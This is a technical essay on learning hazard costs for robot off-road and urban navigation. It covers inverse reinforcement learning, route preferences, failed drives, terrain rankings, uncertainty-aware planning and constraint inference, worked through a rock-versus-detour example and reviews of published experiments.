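Labeling errors on common terrain can do more damage than errors on the hazard. Suppose rock costs 100 and grass costs 1, but an automatic system labels 5% of grass cells as rock. A network that can't tell those cells from other grass learns their average cost, 5.95. This lowers h, the ratio of rock cost to grass cost, from 100 to about 17, and the robot drives over the rock on the 60-cell map. *Scene-Agnostic Traversability Labeling and Estimation via a Multimodal Self-supervised Framework* (2025) proposes adding sparse labels from laser scans to reduce errors in automatic image labels.

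A label that is correct for one vehicle may be wrong for another. *FLINT* (2026) points out that labels made from driving reflect the capability of the vehicle used. A trail that a motorcycle has used is not necessarily passable for a truck. The system in *Towards Capability-Aware Traversability Navigation for Unstructured Environments* (2026) learns general labels from many robots, then marks down terrain that a particular robot cannot cross. *DGT-Map* (2026) makes cost depend on the vehicle and its direction of travel as well as the place. Speed can matter even for lethal labels. *Learning When to Jump for Off-road Navigation* (2026) gives the example of a ditch that a map marks as impassable but a vehicle could jump. In all these cases, h depends on the vehicle or how it moves as well as on the rock.

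Labels and demonstrations can also contradict each other. If vibration measurements suggest a cost of 2 for rock, but the driver's detour implies at least 4, the driver may be worried about the tyres, the measurements may come from a sturdier vehicle, or the driver may be too cautious. Combining the losses with a weight of 1 would give a cost of 3.5, which matches neither estimate and sends the robot over the rock. It makes more sense to find the cause of the disagreement before choosing a weight.

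The engineer can look for such contradictions by checking whether each label falls within the range that the demonstrations allow. Drivers have both avoided and crossed bushes, which limits their range to 2 to 4, so the check can catch labels that are too low or too high. For rock, the check can catch only labels below 4, so a mistaken label of 2,000 would pass just as a label of 20 would.

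## What do rejected routes, failures and rankings add?

A driver who refuses to cross rock can still compare two routes on a screen. Suppose the engineer shows the direct route, with 8 ordinary cells and 2 rock cells, next to a 60-cell way round, and the driver rejects the direct route. Then

60 ≤ 8 + 2h, so h ≥ 26

and nobody has had to drive either route. If the way round is 120 cells long and the driver now finds the crossing acceptable by comparison, h is at most 56. Recorded detours could never have supplied that upper bound.

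The driver has to judge the crossing against another route. A driver who marks it as acceptable without seeing an alternative may only mean that the vehicle would survive it, which puts no limit on h. Without an alternative, the label "bad" is also ambiguous. If the alternative is the 16-cell detour that the driver took, rejecting the direct route gives h ≥ 4, which the engineer already knew from the recording.

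Even two routes that the driver would never take can be worth comparing. Suppose one crosses 2 rock cells and 8 ordinary cells, and the other crosses 1 rock cell and 40 ordinary cells. A driver who prefers the shorter one implies that 8 + 2h ≤ 40 + h, so h is at most 32. A demonstration only compares the best route with the rest, so it can't provide this. (A driver who thinks the rock is lethal will reject both routes, and h still has no upper bound.)

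### Marking bad routes in CRESTE

Zhang and colleagues added judgements of this kind to IRL in CRESTE, the urban robot whose goal weight they set by hand. Their procedure starts with three hours of expert driving:

1. Train the reward function on the expert's routes alone.
2. Plan a route in each training scene, with the same start and goal as the expert's, and pick out the scenes where the two diverge.
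3. Generate ten alternative routes for each scene by pushing three points on the expert's route to one side and drawing a path through them.
4. Ask a person to mark the alternatives that show unwanted behaviour. One to five marks per scene improved the learned reward significantly.
5. Retrain on the expert's routes and the marked ones, then return to step 2 until the planned routes match the person's preferences.

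The reward function is trained to maximise

J(expert) − [α J(marked) + (1 − α) J(planner)]

where J is the total reward of a route and "planner" is the behaviour that is best under the current rewards. The weight α is 0 in the first step, which gives ordinary IRL, and 0.5 in the retraining. At α = 1 the method would learn only from the comparison between expert and marked routes.

Suppose the expert takes the 16-cell detour and the person marks the direct route as bad. Ignoring discounting, the objective has these values:

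| h | Planner takes | Objective, α = 0 | Objective, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | direct route | −2 | −2 |
| 5 | detour | 0 | 1 |
| 20 | detour | 0 | 16 |
| 100 | detour | 0 | 96 |

Without the mark, the objective stops rising when the cost of rock, h, reaches 4, where the planner starts to match the expert. Adding the mark makes the objective equal h − 4 from there on, so training keeps raising the cost of rock without limit. Zhang and colleagues start from a model in which the probability of preferring the expert's route levels off as the difference in reward grows, but they then maximise the difference itself, which doesn't level off. They therefore need a separate regularisation term to limit the rewards, and they chose its weight themselves.

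In theory, the marked routes add no information to an optimal demonstration, because they share its start and goal and its optimality already implies that they are no better. They can still help in practice. The ordinary training loop corrects only the routes that the planner currently favours, so a network trained on three hours of driving may never get a strong correction for kerbs, which the marks supply. The unmarked alternatives could also have provided upper bounds on cost, for example if one of them crossed a low kerb, but the objective doesn't use them.

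The field tests measured how often an operator had to intervene, usually because the robot strayed from preferences such as keeping to the pavement. Zhang and colleagues tested the marked routes and a better perception system separately. That system fills in hidden parts of the map and separates fixed objects, moving objects and elevation. Averaged over five sites, two of them in the training data, the results were:

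| Trained with | Interventions per 100 m |
|---|---|
| neither | 10.9 |
| better perception only | 7.4 |
| marked routes only | 4.2 |
| both | 1.8 |

The marked routes reduced interventions by 61% without the better perception and by 75% with it. The better perception reduced them by 32% without the marked routes and by 57% with them. Each version drove each course of about 100 m only twice, but the four versions ranked in the same order at all five sites, so the benefit of the marks is probably real. All four versions had a separate module to prevent serious collisions, so the tests show little about the learned cost of a wall.

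Other gains in the same experiments come from perception. At a sixth site, the full system needed 0.76 interventions per 100 m with a camera and laser scanner but 1.38 with a single camera. On a 1.9 km course, the full system needed one intervention, while PACER, a system that builds costmaps from a ranking of terrains, needed 48 in 1.3 km. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of PACER's failures to missed gaps in kerbs and to changes in light and weather. This comparison doesn't measure how much the marked routes contributed.

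### Allowing the recorded route to lose

CRESTE treats the expert's route as the best one in every scene. *CHOP* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Each camera image from its recorded robot drives was given four candidate routes: the recorded one, copies of it rotated to the left and to the right, and one on whichever side the annotator thought the robot should favour. Eight annotators compared the routes in pairs, which gave more than 1.1 million comparisons. They sometimes preferred an alternative to the recorded route, which could contain joystick errors or a poor decision by the operator.

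An annotator can correct the earlier clipped-rock problem, where one careless drive kept h near 4, by ranking the clean detour above the clipped one. An engineer then doesn't have to guess how far to shift the route.

The researchers used the comparisons to adapt three existing navigation networks. Training on the annotators' favourite route cut near-collisions on held-out drives by 49.7% compared with training on the recorded routes. Learning a score from all the comparisons and optimising that score cut near-collisions by 53.1%. The gap was wider on a four-legged robot, where the first method reduced collisions and interventions by 46.4% and the second by 80.1%. The losing routes therefore seem to add useful information, although the two methods also train the networks differently.

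The score applies to a whole route in one image, so it doesn't give another planner a cost for rock. Seneviratne and colleagues also discard comparisons that annotators labelled "no preference" or "both bad". Discarding them is reasonable for teaching a robot to avoid obstacles, but ties are the best evidence about scale. If a driver can't choose between the direct route and a 48-cell detour, then 8 + 2h = 48, so h = 20.

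### Learning from failed drives

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (2016), Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson presented what they believed was the first IRL algorithm to use both successful and failed demonstrations. The ambiguity of rewards motivated their work. In a simulated room with an obstacle, ordinary maximum-entropy IRL learned a reward that was flat around the obstacle. Their algorithm, which also used failed runs, learned a low reward there.

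The algorithm keeps two weights for each feature and adds them to get the reward. It adjusts the first until the planner's feature totals match those of the successful runs, as usual. It sets the second to

(planner's total − failed runs' total) / λ

If the failed runs cross 2 rock cells on average and the planner crosses none, the second weight for rock is −2/λ. This adds 2 to the cost of rock if λ is 1, and 20 if λ is 0.1. The algorithm starts with a large λ, so failures have little effect at first, and lowers it to a floor that the user chooses. The failures show that the cost of rock should rise, but the user's floor for λ determines by how much.

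Failures helped most when the successful runs showed only how to reach the target. In that case, adding failures made the robot much better at avoiding the obstacle. When the successful runs already avoided the obstacle, ordinary IRL avoided it about as well as the method that also used failures. For a test with real data, the researchers recorded 47 expert runs of a robot moving around a person. For safety, they produced the 59 failures by deliberately driving badly in a simulator. Deliberate failures are easy to collect, but someone trying to hit an obstacle reveals nothing about how much extra distance is worth travelling to avoid it.

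Accidental failures are harder to interpret. As Shiarlis and colleagues point out, a failed run may be wrong throughout or wrong in one respect only. If the robot breaks an axle on the direct route, for example, driving over the 8 cells of grass was not a mistake. Even an engineer who knows that the rock caused the break still needs to know how much extra driving the owner would accept to avoid a repair. Suppose that one crossing in ten breaks an axle and that the owner considers a repair as bad as 400 cells of driving. The average damage is 40 per crossing, or 20 per rock cell, and adding the ordinary cost of driving makes h 21. The direct route then costs 50, so the robot should cross the rock rather than drive 60 cells. If a repair is as bad as 800 cells of driving, h is 41, the direct route costs 90, and the robot should go round. The engineer can estimate how often axles break from records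 of failures and a count of successful crossings, but can't learn from them how bad the owner considers a repair.

Recent work has the same gap. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, train a robot on 200,000 recorded moves, a tenth of them from runs that ended in a collision. One network estimates how good each move is and learns from both kinds of run. A second network chooses the moves and learns only from the successes, so it never imitates a crash. In three simulated rooms, the collision rates were:

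| Training | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| failures used only to estimate values | 10.9% |
| successes only, same algorithm | 12.3% |
| copying successful actions | 13.1% |
| failures and successes mixed together | 14.8% |

The improvement over successes alone is smaller than the variation between that version's own runs (about 2.7 percentage points). With mixed data, adding failures carelessly was worse than leaving them out. But Wang and colleagues wrote the reward function themselves, including the collision penalty, so the robot learned from the failures where collisions happen, not how heavily to penalize them.

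### Ranking patches of ground

Comparing two patches of ground is easier than comparing two routes. A person clicks on a rock and a bush and says which is worse. If the rock is worse, then h ≥ b, where h is the cost of a rock cell and b is the cost of a bush cell. The earlier drives showed that b is between 2 and 4, so the comparison guarantees only that h ≥ 2. This is weaker than the bound h ≥ 4 from the recorded detour.

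Schwaiger, Seyser and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Priors to Field Adaptation*, argue for such rankings because numerical scores are specific to the robot that produced them. One team may score grass 0.9 and another 0.6, but both can agree that grass is easier than rock. Engineers can also convert almost any other label into a ranking, which lets them pool data from many sources. The argument works for differences in scale, but not when the order itself differs between robots. Stairs may be easier than deep mud for a legged robot but harder for a wheeled one.

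Schwaiger and colleagues acknowledge that an ordering shows which region is easier but "not by how much", so their training procedure has to supply the size of the difference. It gives every patch a score between 0 and 1 and penalises any ranked pair whose scores differ by less than 0.5. Given "grass is easier than bush" and "bush is easier than rock", the ideal scores are close to 1, 0.5 and 0, whether the rock would scratch the vehicle or destroy it. The range has no room for a fourth terrain ranked below rock with another gap of 0.5. If a planner used 1 minus the score as a cost, grass would have a cost near 0, the same problem as with costs rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

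The system learns to recognise terrain from the rankings. It starts with 307 comparisons that a language model wrote in words, then trains on pairs of points that people ranked in images. With the written comparisons alone, its predictions disagreed with people's rankings 26.3% of the time, counting scores within 0.25 as ties. After training on about 20,000 human comparisons, they disagreed 12.3% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a larger network built for the task. In one check, however, the part of the trained model that best matched the word "ditch" had a high traversability score. Ditches may be too rare in the rankings to correct this, or the automatic description of that part of the model may be wrong.

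A person can also say how strongly they prefer one patch to the other. In the system of Mao, Warnell and colleagues (2025), in *Terrain Costmap Generation via Scaled Preference Conditioning*, the user clicks on two patches and gives the preference a strength s from 0 to 1, which the system relates to their costs by

(1 + s) / 2 = 1 / (1 + exp(−(cost of worse patch − cost of better patch)))

A strength of 0.9 corresponds to a cost difference of 2.9, and 0.99 to a difference of 5.3, but few people could say which of the two strengths they mean.

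Mao and colleagues compared the system with PACER, their earlier one, which accepts only an order, on aerial maps of seven places. Using strengths lowered the extra true cost of the planned route in five of them (1.4 against PACER's 9.6 in the first). PACER often rejected a route over mildly disliked ground even when its shorter length made it more efficient. In the other two places, PACER's routes had the lower extra cost (6.8 against 25.5 in one).

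But the new system also had help in the tests. Its costs are correct only up to scale, so the researchers stretched each map to match the lowest and highest true costs before using it. Suppose the strengths show that a bush's cost lies one tenth of the way from grass to rock. Costs of 1, 1.5 and 6 for grass, bush and rock fit this, and so do 1, 11 and 101. With the first set, the robot crosses the rock on the map with the 60-cell detour, and with the second it goes round. In the field, nobody would know the true highest cost, which is the number the engineer is looking for.

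### Why the lengths have to differ

A comparison between patches doesn't measure the cost of distance. Adding a constant to the cost of every cell changes h, as in the earlier example, but it raises the costs of both patches equally, so the person's answer still fits the new costs. The same is true when the person compares two routes of 10 cells each. Only a comparison between routes of different lengths can rule out this change.

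Here is what four questions about the rock reveal, with an ordinary cell costing 1.

| The driver compares | and prefers | so |
|---|---|---|
| a rock cell with a bush cell | the bush | h ≥ b |
| 9 ordinary cells and 1 rock with 7 ordinary cells and 3 bushes | the bushes | h − 1 ≥ 3(b − 1) |
| 8 ordinary cells and 2 rocks with 60 ordinary cells | the detour | h ≥ 26 |
| 8 ordinary cells and 2 rocks with 120 ordinary cells | the crossing | h ≤ 56 |

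The routes in the second row are equally long. The answer shows that a rock's extra cost over ordinary ground is at least three times a bush's. This is more information than a ranking gives, but it doesn't determine the size of either extra cost. The last two rows measure the cost of rock in cells of driving, which is the unit the planner needs.

Theoretical results support this. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives examples in which people compare segments of one fixed length, one or two steps, and never make a mistake, yet the comparisons don't determine the best behaviour. Skalse and colleagues instead consider comparisons between route fragments of any length, including an empty one. If the noise in the answers has a known exponential form and the data are unlimited, these comparisons determine the reward of every possible move. Comparing a single move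 with an empty route tests whether the move is worth making at all, which fixes the zero point that patches lack.

The engineer can infer how strong a preference is from how often the answers vary, just as with an expert's mistakes. If λ is unknown, the engineer can again vary the length of the detour until the answers split evenly.

When people compare routes, they may also judge the driver's decision rather than add up costs. Suppose the only route to a goal crosses rock. One annotator marks it as bad because it crosses rock, and another accepts it because the driver had no better choice. A learner that treats the second answer as a judgment of total cost will set h too low. Showing both routes on the same map, with the same start and goal, mostly avoids this confusion.

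### Which questions are worth asking

A question is worth asking if the engineer can't predict the answer but the driver won't hesitate over it. In symbols, its value is

H(answer) − average over h of H(answer given h)

where H is the entropy in bits. The first term is high when the learner doesn't know what the driver will choose, and the second when the driver would be close to tossing a coin.

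Suppose h is equally likely to be 5 or 100 and the noise has the standard form with λ = 1. Asking the driver to choose between the direct route and the 16-cell detour gives about 0.06 bits of information about h, because the driver will almost certainly choose the detour either way. Asking about the 60-cell detour instead gives a full bit, about sixteen times as much, because the two values of h lead to different choices.

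*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for good questions. Its algorithm draws several possible sets of weights from its current distribution over weights, plans the best route for each, and selects the pair of routes whose comparison is expected to give the most information. If every set of weights gives the same route, the algorithm changes the surfaces of the streets on the shortest path until the routes differ. On the field with the 16-cell detour, this would mean changing the ground only in an imagined map, so nobody would have to drive there.

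In a test of the algorithm, 25 people answered six questions per task. In a delivery task with different street surfaces, the median correlation between the learned rewards and the intended ones was 0.78 with the algorithm's questions. It was 0.57 when the questions used random routes on random maps, and 0.38 when they used variations on the current best guess. People also found the algorithm's questions easier to answer. Random routes had done well in simulation partly because they didn't have to reach the goal, which made them more varied, but people found them harder to interpret.

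These scores are weaker evidence about scale than they appear. The intended reward penalized each unit of path length by 1, plus another 5 on asphalt and 0.1 on paving, so the total penalty for asphalt was about 5.5 times that for paving. Tung and colleagues told participants to avoid asphalt and that grass might waste energy, but such instructions don't convey a ratio of 5.5. The correlation also barely depends on the weight on path length. If all the features had the same range, a learner that got every surface weight right and gave path length no weight would still score 0.98. For a planner that must weigh a hazard against a detour, a better test would be to hold back a few questions about long detours and count how many answers the learned costs predict correctly.

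The number of labels varies widely between these projects. The eight annotators for *CHOP* made at least 140,000 comparisons each, on average. The terrain rankings took about 20,000 comparisons, and each person in the delivery study answered six questions. The larger collections mostly teach a network what obstacles and terrain look like, which takes many images. Even there, more comparisons don't always help. Schwaiger and colleagues found that 27,281 written comparisons gave worse starting scores than their original 307. The penalty for rock, measured in cells of driving, is a single number, and a few well-chosen questions can determine it if the driver answers consistently. An engineer with a limited budget could therefore use cheap patch rankings to teach the robot to recognise rock, and save the driver's time for comparing a rock crossing with a long way round.

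## How can a robot act safely while the hazard cost is unknown?

On the map with the 60-cell way round, the robot has to choose a route even if nobody has asked the driver about rock. It can keep several possible values of the relative hazard cost h, rather than settling on one first, and look for a route that is tolerable under most of them.

### Keeping several costs

Bayesian IRL does this with probabilities. The engineer starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each cost function before any drive is recorded. The software multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the recorded drives under that cost function, then rescales the results to add up to one. The new probabilities are the posterior.

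Suppose the prior gives h an equal chance of being 5, 10, 15, 20 or 70. Under the maximum-entropy model, one recording of the 16-cell detour lowers the probability of 5 from 20% to 18%, and twenty recordings lower it to 2%. The other four values stay as likely as each other for any realistic number of drives. The posterior therefore represents the ambiguity correctly, but the engineer set its upper end by including 70 in the prior, and no drive can add a value that the prior leaves out.

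### Planning for the worst part of the range

Assume for simplicity that the five values are still equally likely. Their mean is 24, so the direct route costs 8 + 2 × 24 = 56 on average, and a planner that minimises average cost crosses the rock. It would make the same choice if it were certain that h was 24, so keeping the whole range of values doesn't change its decision.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does use the range. The worst 40% of the values are 20 and 70, which average 45, so the direct route costs 98 and the planner takes the 60-cell detour. If the detour is 120 cells long, the direct route costs less and even this planner crosses the rock. To keep it off the rock in that case, an engineer must average only the worst 20%, which is the single value 70 and raises the cost of the direct route to 148.

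The engineer has to choose the fraction. The route also depends on the highest value in the prior, as it did on the cap on h when averaging the compatible set. Raising that value from 70 to 90 would make even the average-cost planner go round the rock on the 60-cell map.

### A test with unfamiliar mud

*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) tested a Bayesian method in a simulated village with asphalt, grass and mud. A person drove the robot in an area without mud and kept almost entirely to the asphalt. The software then computed a posterior over 64 reward functions, in which each terrain had a weight of −2, −1, 0 or 1.

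The method turns this posterior into a single costmap. For each terrain, it scores how evenly the probability is spread over the four weights, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the score is above a threshold, the method uses the lowest possible weight. Otherwise it uses the average.

The researchers tried a flat prior and one that favored some terrains over others, and compared both with ordinary maximum-entropy IRL. Each entry shows the share of the route in mud, then the route's length, averaged over five runs.

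| Scenario | Maximum entropy | Flat prior | Informed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31%, 327 | 21%, 336 | 6%, 343 |
| 2 | 17%, 267 | 0%, 436 | 0%, 431 |
| 3 | 90%, 465 | 0%, 455 | 0%, 493 |

The Bayesian versions avoided mud completely in two of the three scenarios. Maximum-entropy IRL left the weight of mud at its starting value of 0 because no demonstration or planned route in training contained mud. It learned a weight of −0.30 for grass, so a robot using these weights preferred mud to grass.

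But the robot never used the rule for uncertain terrain. The threshold was 0.99, and mud scored 0.98 with the flat prior and 0.80 with the informed one, so the robot used average weights throughout. The average for mud was low largely because of the range the researchers had chosen. Four equally likely weights from −2 to 1 average −0.5, while asphalt had a learned weight of 1. The experiment is good evidence for a pessimistic default on unseen terrain, but it provides little evidence about planning for the worst case. With a threshold of 0.95, the flat-prior version would have given grass and mud the same weight of −2, leaving the robot no reason to choose grass over mud.

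### Ensembles off road

A neural network can represent too many cost functions to list, so engineers often use an ensemble, which is a set of networks trained separately on the same task. They treat the cost as uncertain where the networks' predicted costs differ.

Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation*, trained 16 networks on about an hour of aggressive off-road driving. Each training step picks one network at random, plans a route on its costmap and corrects that network alone. On the vehicle, all 16 networks produce a costmap, and the software computes the CVaR of the 16 costs in every cell. A setting of 0.9 averages the highest tenth of them, 0 averages them all, and −0.9 averages the lowest tenth. (A tenth of 16 networks is only one or two.)

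An all-terrain vehicle drove round a 1.6 km course at each setting, and once with a baseline that treated tall objects as obstacles. The distance and speed figures include only autonomous driving.

| Costmap | Distance | Average speed | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle baseline | 1,465 m | 3.21 m/s | 7 |
| Ensemble, −0.9 | 1,482 m | 3.25 m/s | 4 |
| Ensemble, 0 | 1,498 m | 3.29 m/s | 3 |
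| Ensemble, 0.9 | 1,592 m | 3.14 m/s | 4 |

The cautious setting took the vehicle around grass about 25 cm high that the other settings drove through. The autonomous part of the trip took about 11% longer, and interventions did not decrease, although a difference of one intervention means little. Triest and colleagues call the choice of setting an open problem. In their later system, TravSUITE, they replaced the ensemble with one network that predicts a probability for each of several cost levels. The cautious setting of that system avoided the cones that the plain version hit.

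### When every network agrees on the wrong cost

An ensemble can agree on a rock cost near 5 even though the data allow far higher values, as in the earlier example of ten networks trained with the same margin. CVaR doesn't help in that case. If five such networks return 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2, the worst 40% average 5.15, so the direct route costs 18.3 and the planner drives over the rock even with CVaR.

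Triest and colleagues found that networks trained in the same way could reach meaningfully different costs. However, when they built an ensemble from weighted sums of features instead, its costmaps hardly changed between the cautious and the bold settings. These simpler models agreed with one another even though they had no more information about rare terrain than the networks did.

A penalty shared by all members of an ensemble can also make their cost estimates agree. The same paper describes an earlier highway-driving method that pushes the cost of unvisited states towards zero to remove artefacts from the costmap. Ensemble members trained with that penalty would all tend to assign a near-zero cost to a hazard that no demonstrator had driven on.

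One remedy is to vary the arbitrary settings. In the earlier comparison of algorithms, varying the margin, step size, starting cost and penalty gave eight costs for rock between 4.1 and 104, all from one recording. Their mean is about 24.5, so a planner using the mean would still cross the rock. The worst quarter, 50 and 104, averages 77, and a planner using that average would detour. The spread represents the ambiguity far better than five copies of one setting do, though it doesn't measure any property of rock.

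### Treating a written cost function as evidence

The same problem arises when an engineer writes the costs by hand. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) gives the example of an engineer who writes a reward for a robot that will encounter dirt paths and grass, but doesn't think of lava. If the robot then encounters lava and optimizes the reward as written, it may drive straight through.

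They propose treating the written reward as evidence about what the engineer wanted, interpreted in the setting for which the engineer wrote it. In terms of costs, the assumption is

P(written costs | true costs) ∝ exp(−β × true cost of the resulting routes)

The resulting routes are the ones the robot would take on the training map if it followed the written costs, and β measures how well the engineer writes those costs. When the training map has no lava, the cost of lava doesn't affect the total cost of these routes. The posterior over the lava cost is then the same as the prior, and a cautious planner assumes that the cost is high.

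To make the calculation manageable, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plan routes on the training map with the written costs, then run IRL on those routes as if an expert had driven them. The result has the same ambiguity as IRL from real demonstrations. If an engineer writes a rock cost of 5 and tests it only on the 16-cell map, the robot takes the detour, and the method learns roughly that h is at least 4. It treats 5 as one of many values that would have produced the same detour. That seems right if the engineer only adjusted the number until the route looked sensible, but it discards useful information if the engineer measured the cost.

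In simulations, the robot reliably avoided lava when it had a separate feature for each terrain. It also avoided most of the lava when it had only 50 raw sensor readings per cell and the reward was a weighted sum of them. The method did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as "target" before any reasoning about costs began.

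The robot also avoids good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. For an off-road vehicle, it might be a newly paved road. They expect asking the engineer follow-up questions to be key.

### Worst compared with what?

Planning for the worst case brings back the question of units. Suppose two cost functions fit the drives. One gives ordinary ground 1 and rock 70. The other gives ordinary ground 10 and rock 50, so its h is only 5. With a 60-cell way round, the totals are:

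| Cost function | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary 1, rock 70 | 148 | 60 |
| ordinary 10, rock 50 | 180 | 600 |
| worst of the two | 180 | 600 |

The planner crosses the rock because the second function uses bigger numbers. Dividing that function by 10 changes its totals to 18 for crossing and 60 for the detour. The worst cases are then 148 for crossing and 60 for the detour, so the planner detours. An engineer should therefore put all the candidate functions in the same unit, such as cells of ordinary ground, before finding the worst case for each route.

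Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a related problem: adding a constant to a reward can change a cautious choice even where it would not change one based on the average reward. They conclude that rewards need a reference point. If the reference is the starting position, a robot that is very unsure tends to stay where it is. If the reference is the typical mix of terrain from training, the robot tries to reproduce that mix. The terrain reference worked best in their tests, perhaps because the test maps resembled the training map.

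They also compared two ways of taking the worst case. The planner can find the worst cost function for a whole route, or the worst cost for each cell separately. Suppose one function gives rock 5 and mud 50, and another gives rock 50 and mud 5. A route over one cell of each costs 55 under both functions, but 100 if every cell takes its own worst value. The second approach is too pessimistic in theory, but it was substantially more robust in their tests. They suspect this is because they had only a limited sample of cost functions, few of which were pessimistic about every terrain at once.

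*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes caution as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the possible reward functions. The planner also has to account for the likely cost, because low variation alone does not make an action safe. For example, a rock known to cost exactly 100 has no variation in reward.

### Inferring what is forbidden

The robot can treat the hazard as off limits rather than assign it a cost, as in the method of Chou and colleagues described earlier. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) also start from a known cost function, but look for the prohibitions that make the recorded routes most probable.

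If every cell in the rock example costs 1, the direct route costs 10 and the detour costs 16. The maximum-entropy model then gives the detour a probability of about 1 in 400. Forbidding rock removes the direct route and raises that probability to 1.

If there is also a third route, 20 cells long, over grass on the other side, forbidding rock raises the detour's probability to 98%, and forbidding a cell on the third route as well raises it to 100%. Any prohibition that removes an undriven route improves the fit in this way. As Scobee and Sastry point out, the best-fitting set of prohibitions, if nothing limits it, forbids everything that nobody demonstrated.

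Their algorithm therefore adds one prohibition at a time and stops when the fit improves by less than a threshold, which they set to 0.1. In this example, the improvement is the increase in the detour's log probability. Forbidding rock improves the fit by about 6, and forbidding the 20-cell route improves it by only 0.02, so the algorithm correctly forbids only rock. But if that route were 17 cells long, forbidding it would improve the fit by 0.31, and the algorithm would forbid some harmless grass because the driver always chose a route one cell shorter.

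In another test, on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor, the algorithm found the obstacle but missed some of its cells and wrongly marked three cells elsewhere. A lower threshold would have caught more of the obstacle but might also have wrongly marked more cells. The method also needs every demonstration to respect the prohibition, because it will not forbid rock if even one driver clips a rock.

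Later methods keep much of this design. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from the same likelihood. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version that subtracts a penalty for the size of the forbidden set, whose weight the engineer chooses. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) replaces the absolute ban with a limit on the average, such as one rock cell in every ten trips, so demonstrations that occasionally clip a rock no longer contradict the rule. This kind of limit suits hazards that wear the vehicle out better than hazards that destroy it.

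### Forbidden, costly or out of the way

Drivers may leave ground undriven because it is forbidden, is costly, or leads nowhere they wanted to go. The recordings can look the same in all three cases. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, so constraint inference methods generally assume that the reward is known and look for the smallest set of constraints.

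Demonstrations with varied destinations help when drivers have avoided some ground only because it was out of their way. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) learn one set of constraints from several tasks in the same environment. A driver heading for a goal beyond the 17-cell route would cross the grass there and show that it is allowed. Their condition for recovering the constraint exactly is much harder to meet, because it requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, and the constraint must restrict every expert. A map with 1,000 cells and four moves per cell would need 4,000 policies. Kim and colleagues regard exact recovery as a distraction in realistic problems and aim instead for a policy about as safe as the expert's.

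Drives to new destinations don't show whether rock cells are banned or just have a high cost, unless the way round is very long. If h is 1,000, the driver avoids the two rock cells until the way round exceeds 2,008 cells. Up to that point, every drive is also consistent with a ban.

If an existing rule already forbids rock, we can learn even less about its cost from the drives. A driver who obeys the rule takes the 16-cell detour whatever h is, so the lower bound of 4 disappears. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) studies this case, where the learner knows the constraints and has to infer the reward. In its smallest example, an expert chooses between two actions with rewards of 0 and 2. The expert would take the better action 88% of the time, but a rule limits this to 75%. Any reward difference of 1.1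 or more produces the same behaviour, so the data again give only a lower bound.

"Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proves that the learned reward carries over to small changes in the dynamics and to any change in the constraint limits only if the data determine it up to a constant, which restricting the reward to suitable features can achieve. In an experiment on a 36-cell grid, the learner was given the expert's exact behaviour, and the constraints were then lifted. The learned reward lost practically nothing with features for only the 20 boundary cells, and 0.0017 per step with a feature for every cell. When the learner ignored the constraints during training, these losses rose to 0.29 and 0.59 respectively, even though the true reward was at most 0.5 in any cell.

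Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, for an expert whose choices vary, a limit on average hazard has the same effect as some penalty. But the right penalty depends on the map, which matters to anyone who hopes to replace a ban with a penalty. A small penalty keeps the vehicle off the rock if the detour is short, but may be far too small where the detour is long.

A learned ban may not suit another vehicle either. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that safe demonstrations can't separate a hazard from the situations in which hitting it has become unavoidable. For example, a vehicle that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop from 10 m/s. No safe demonstration shows it 8 m from a cliff and driving straight at it at that speed, so the learned ban includes that situation as well as the cliff. A heavier vehicle that brakes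 half as hard needs 20 m to stop. The first vehicle's ban would allow it to drive at the cliff at 10 m/s from 15 m away, where it can no longer stop in time.

### What caution costs

Here is how four planners handle the two rock cells when h is equally likely to be 5, 10, 15, 20 or 70.

| Planner | 60-cell way round | 120-cell way round | No way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| average cost | crosses | crosses | crosses |
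| worst 40% | detour | crosses | crosses |
| worst 20% | detour | detour | crosses |
| rock forbidden | detour | detour | reports no route |

On the first map, caution is worthwhile. Crossing costs 56 on average and the detour costs 60, so 4 cells of extra driving avoid a one-in-five chance of a route that costs 148. On the second map, caution is harder to justify, because the detour costs 64 cells more than crossing does on average and avoids a loss of at most 28. If there is no way round, only the ban keeps the robot off the rock.

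The measured effects of caution on distance and speed vary just as widely. The cautious ensemble drove 6% farther than the neutral one and 5% slower. The Bayesian robot's route in the second village scenario was 63% longer than the one through the mud, but in the third scenario the flat-prior version avoided the mud with a slightly shorter route. In the ensemble trial, the obstacle baseline's rule was so strict that it could not reach a waypoint in tall grass, and the safety driver had to take over.

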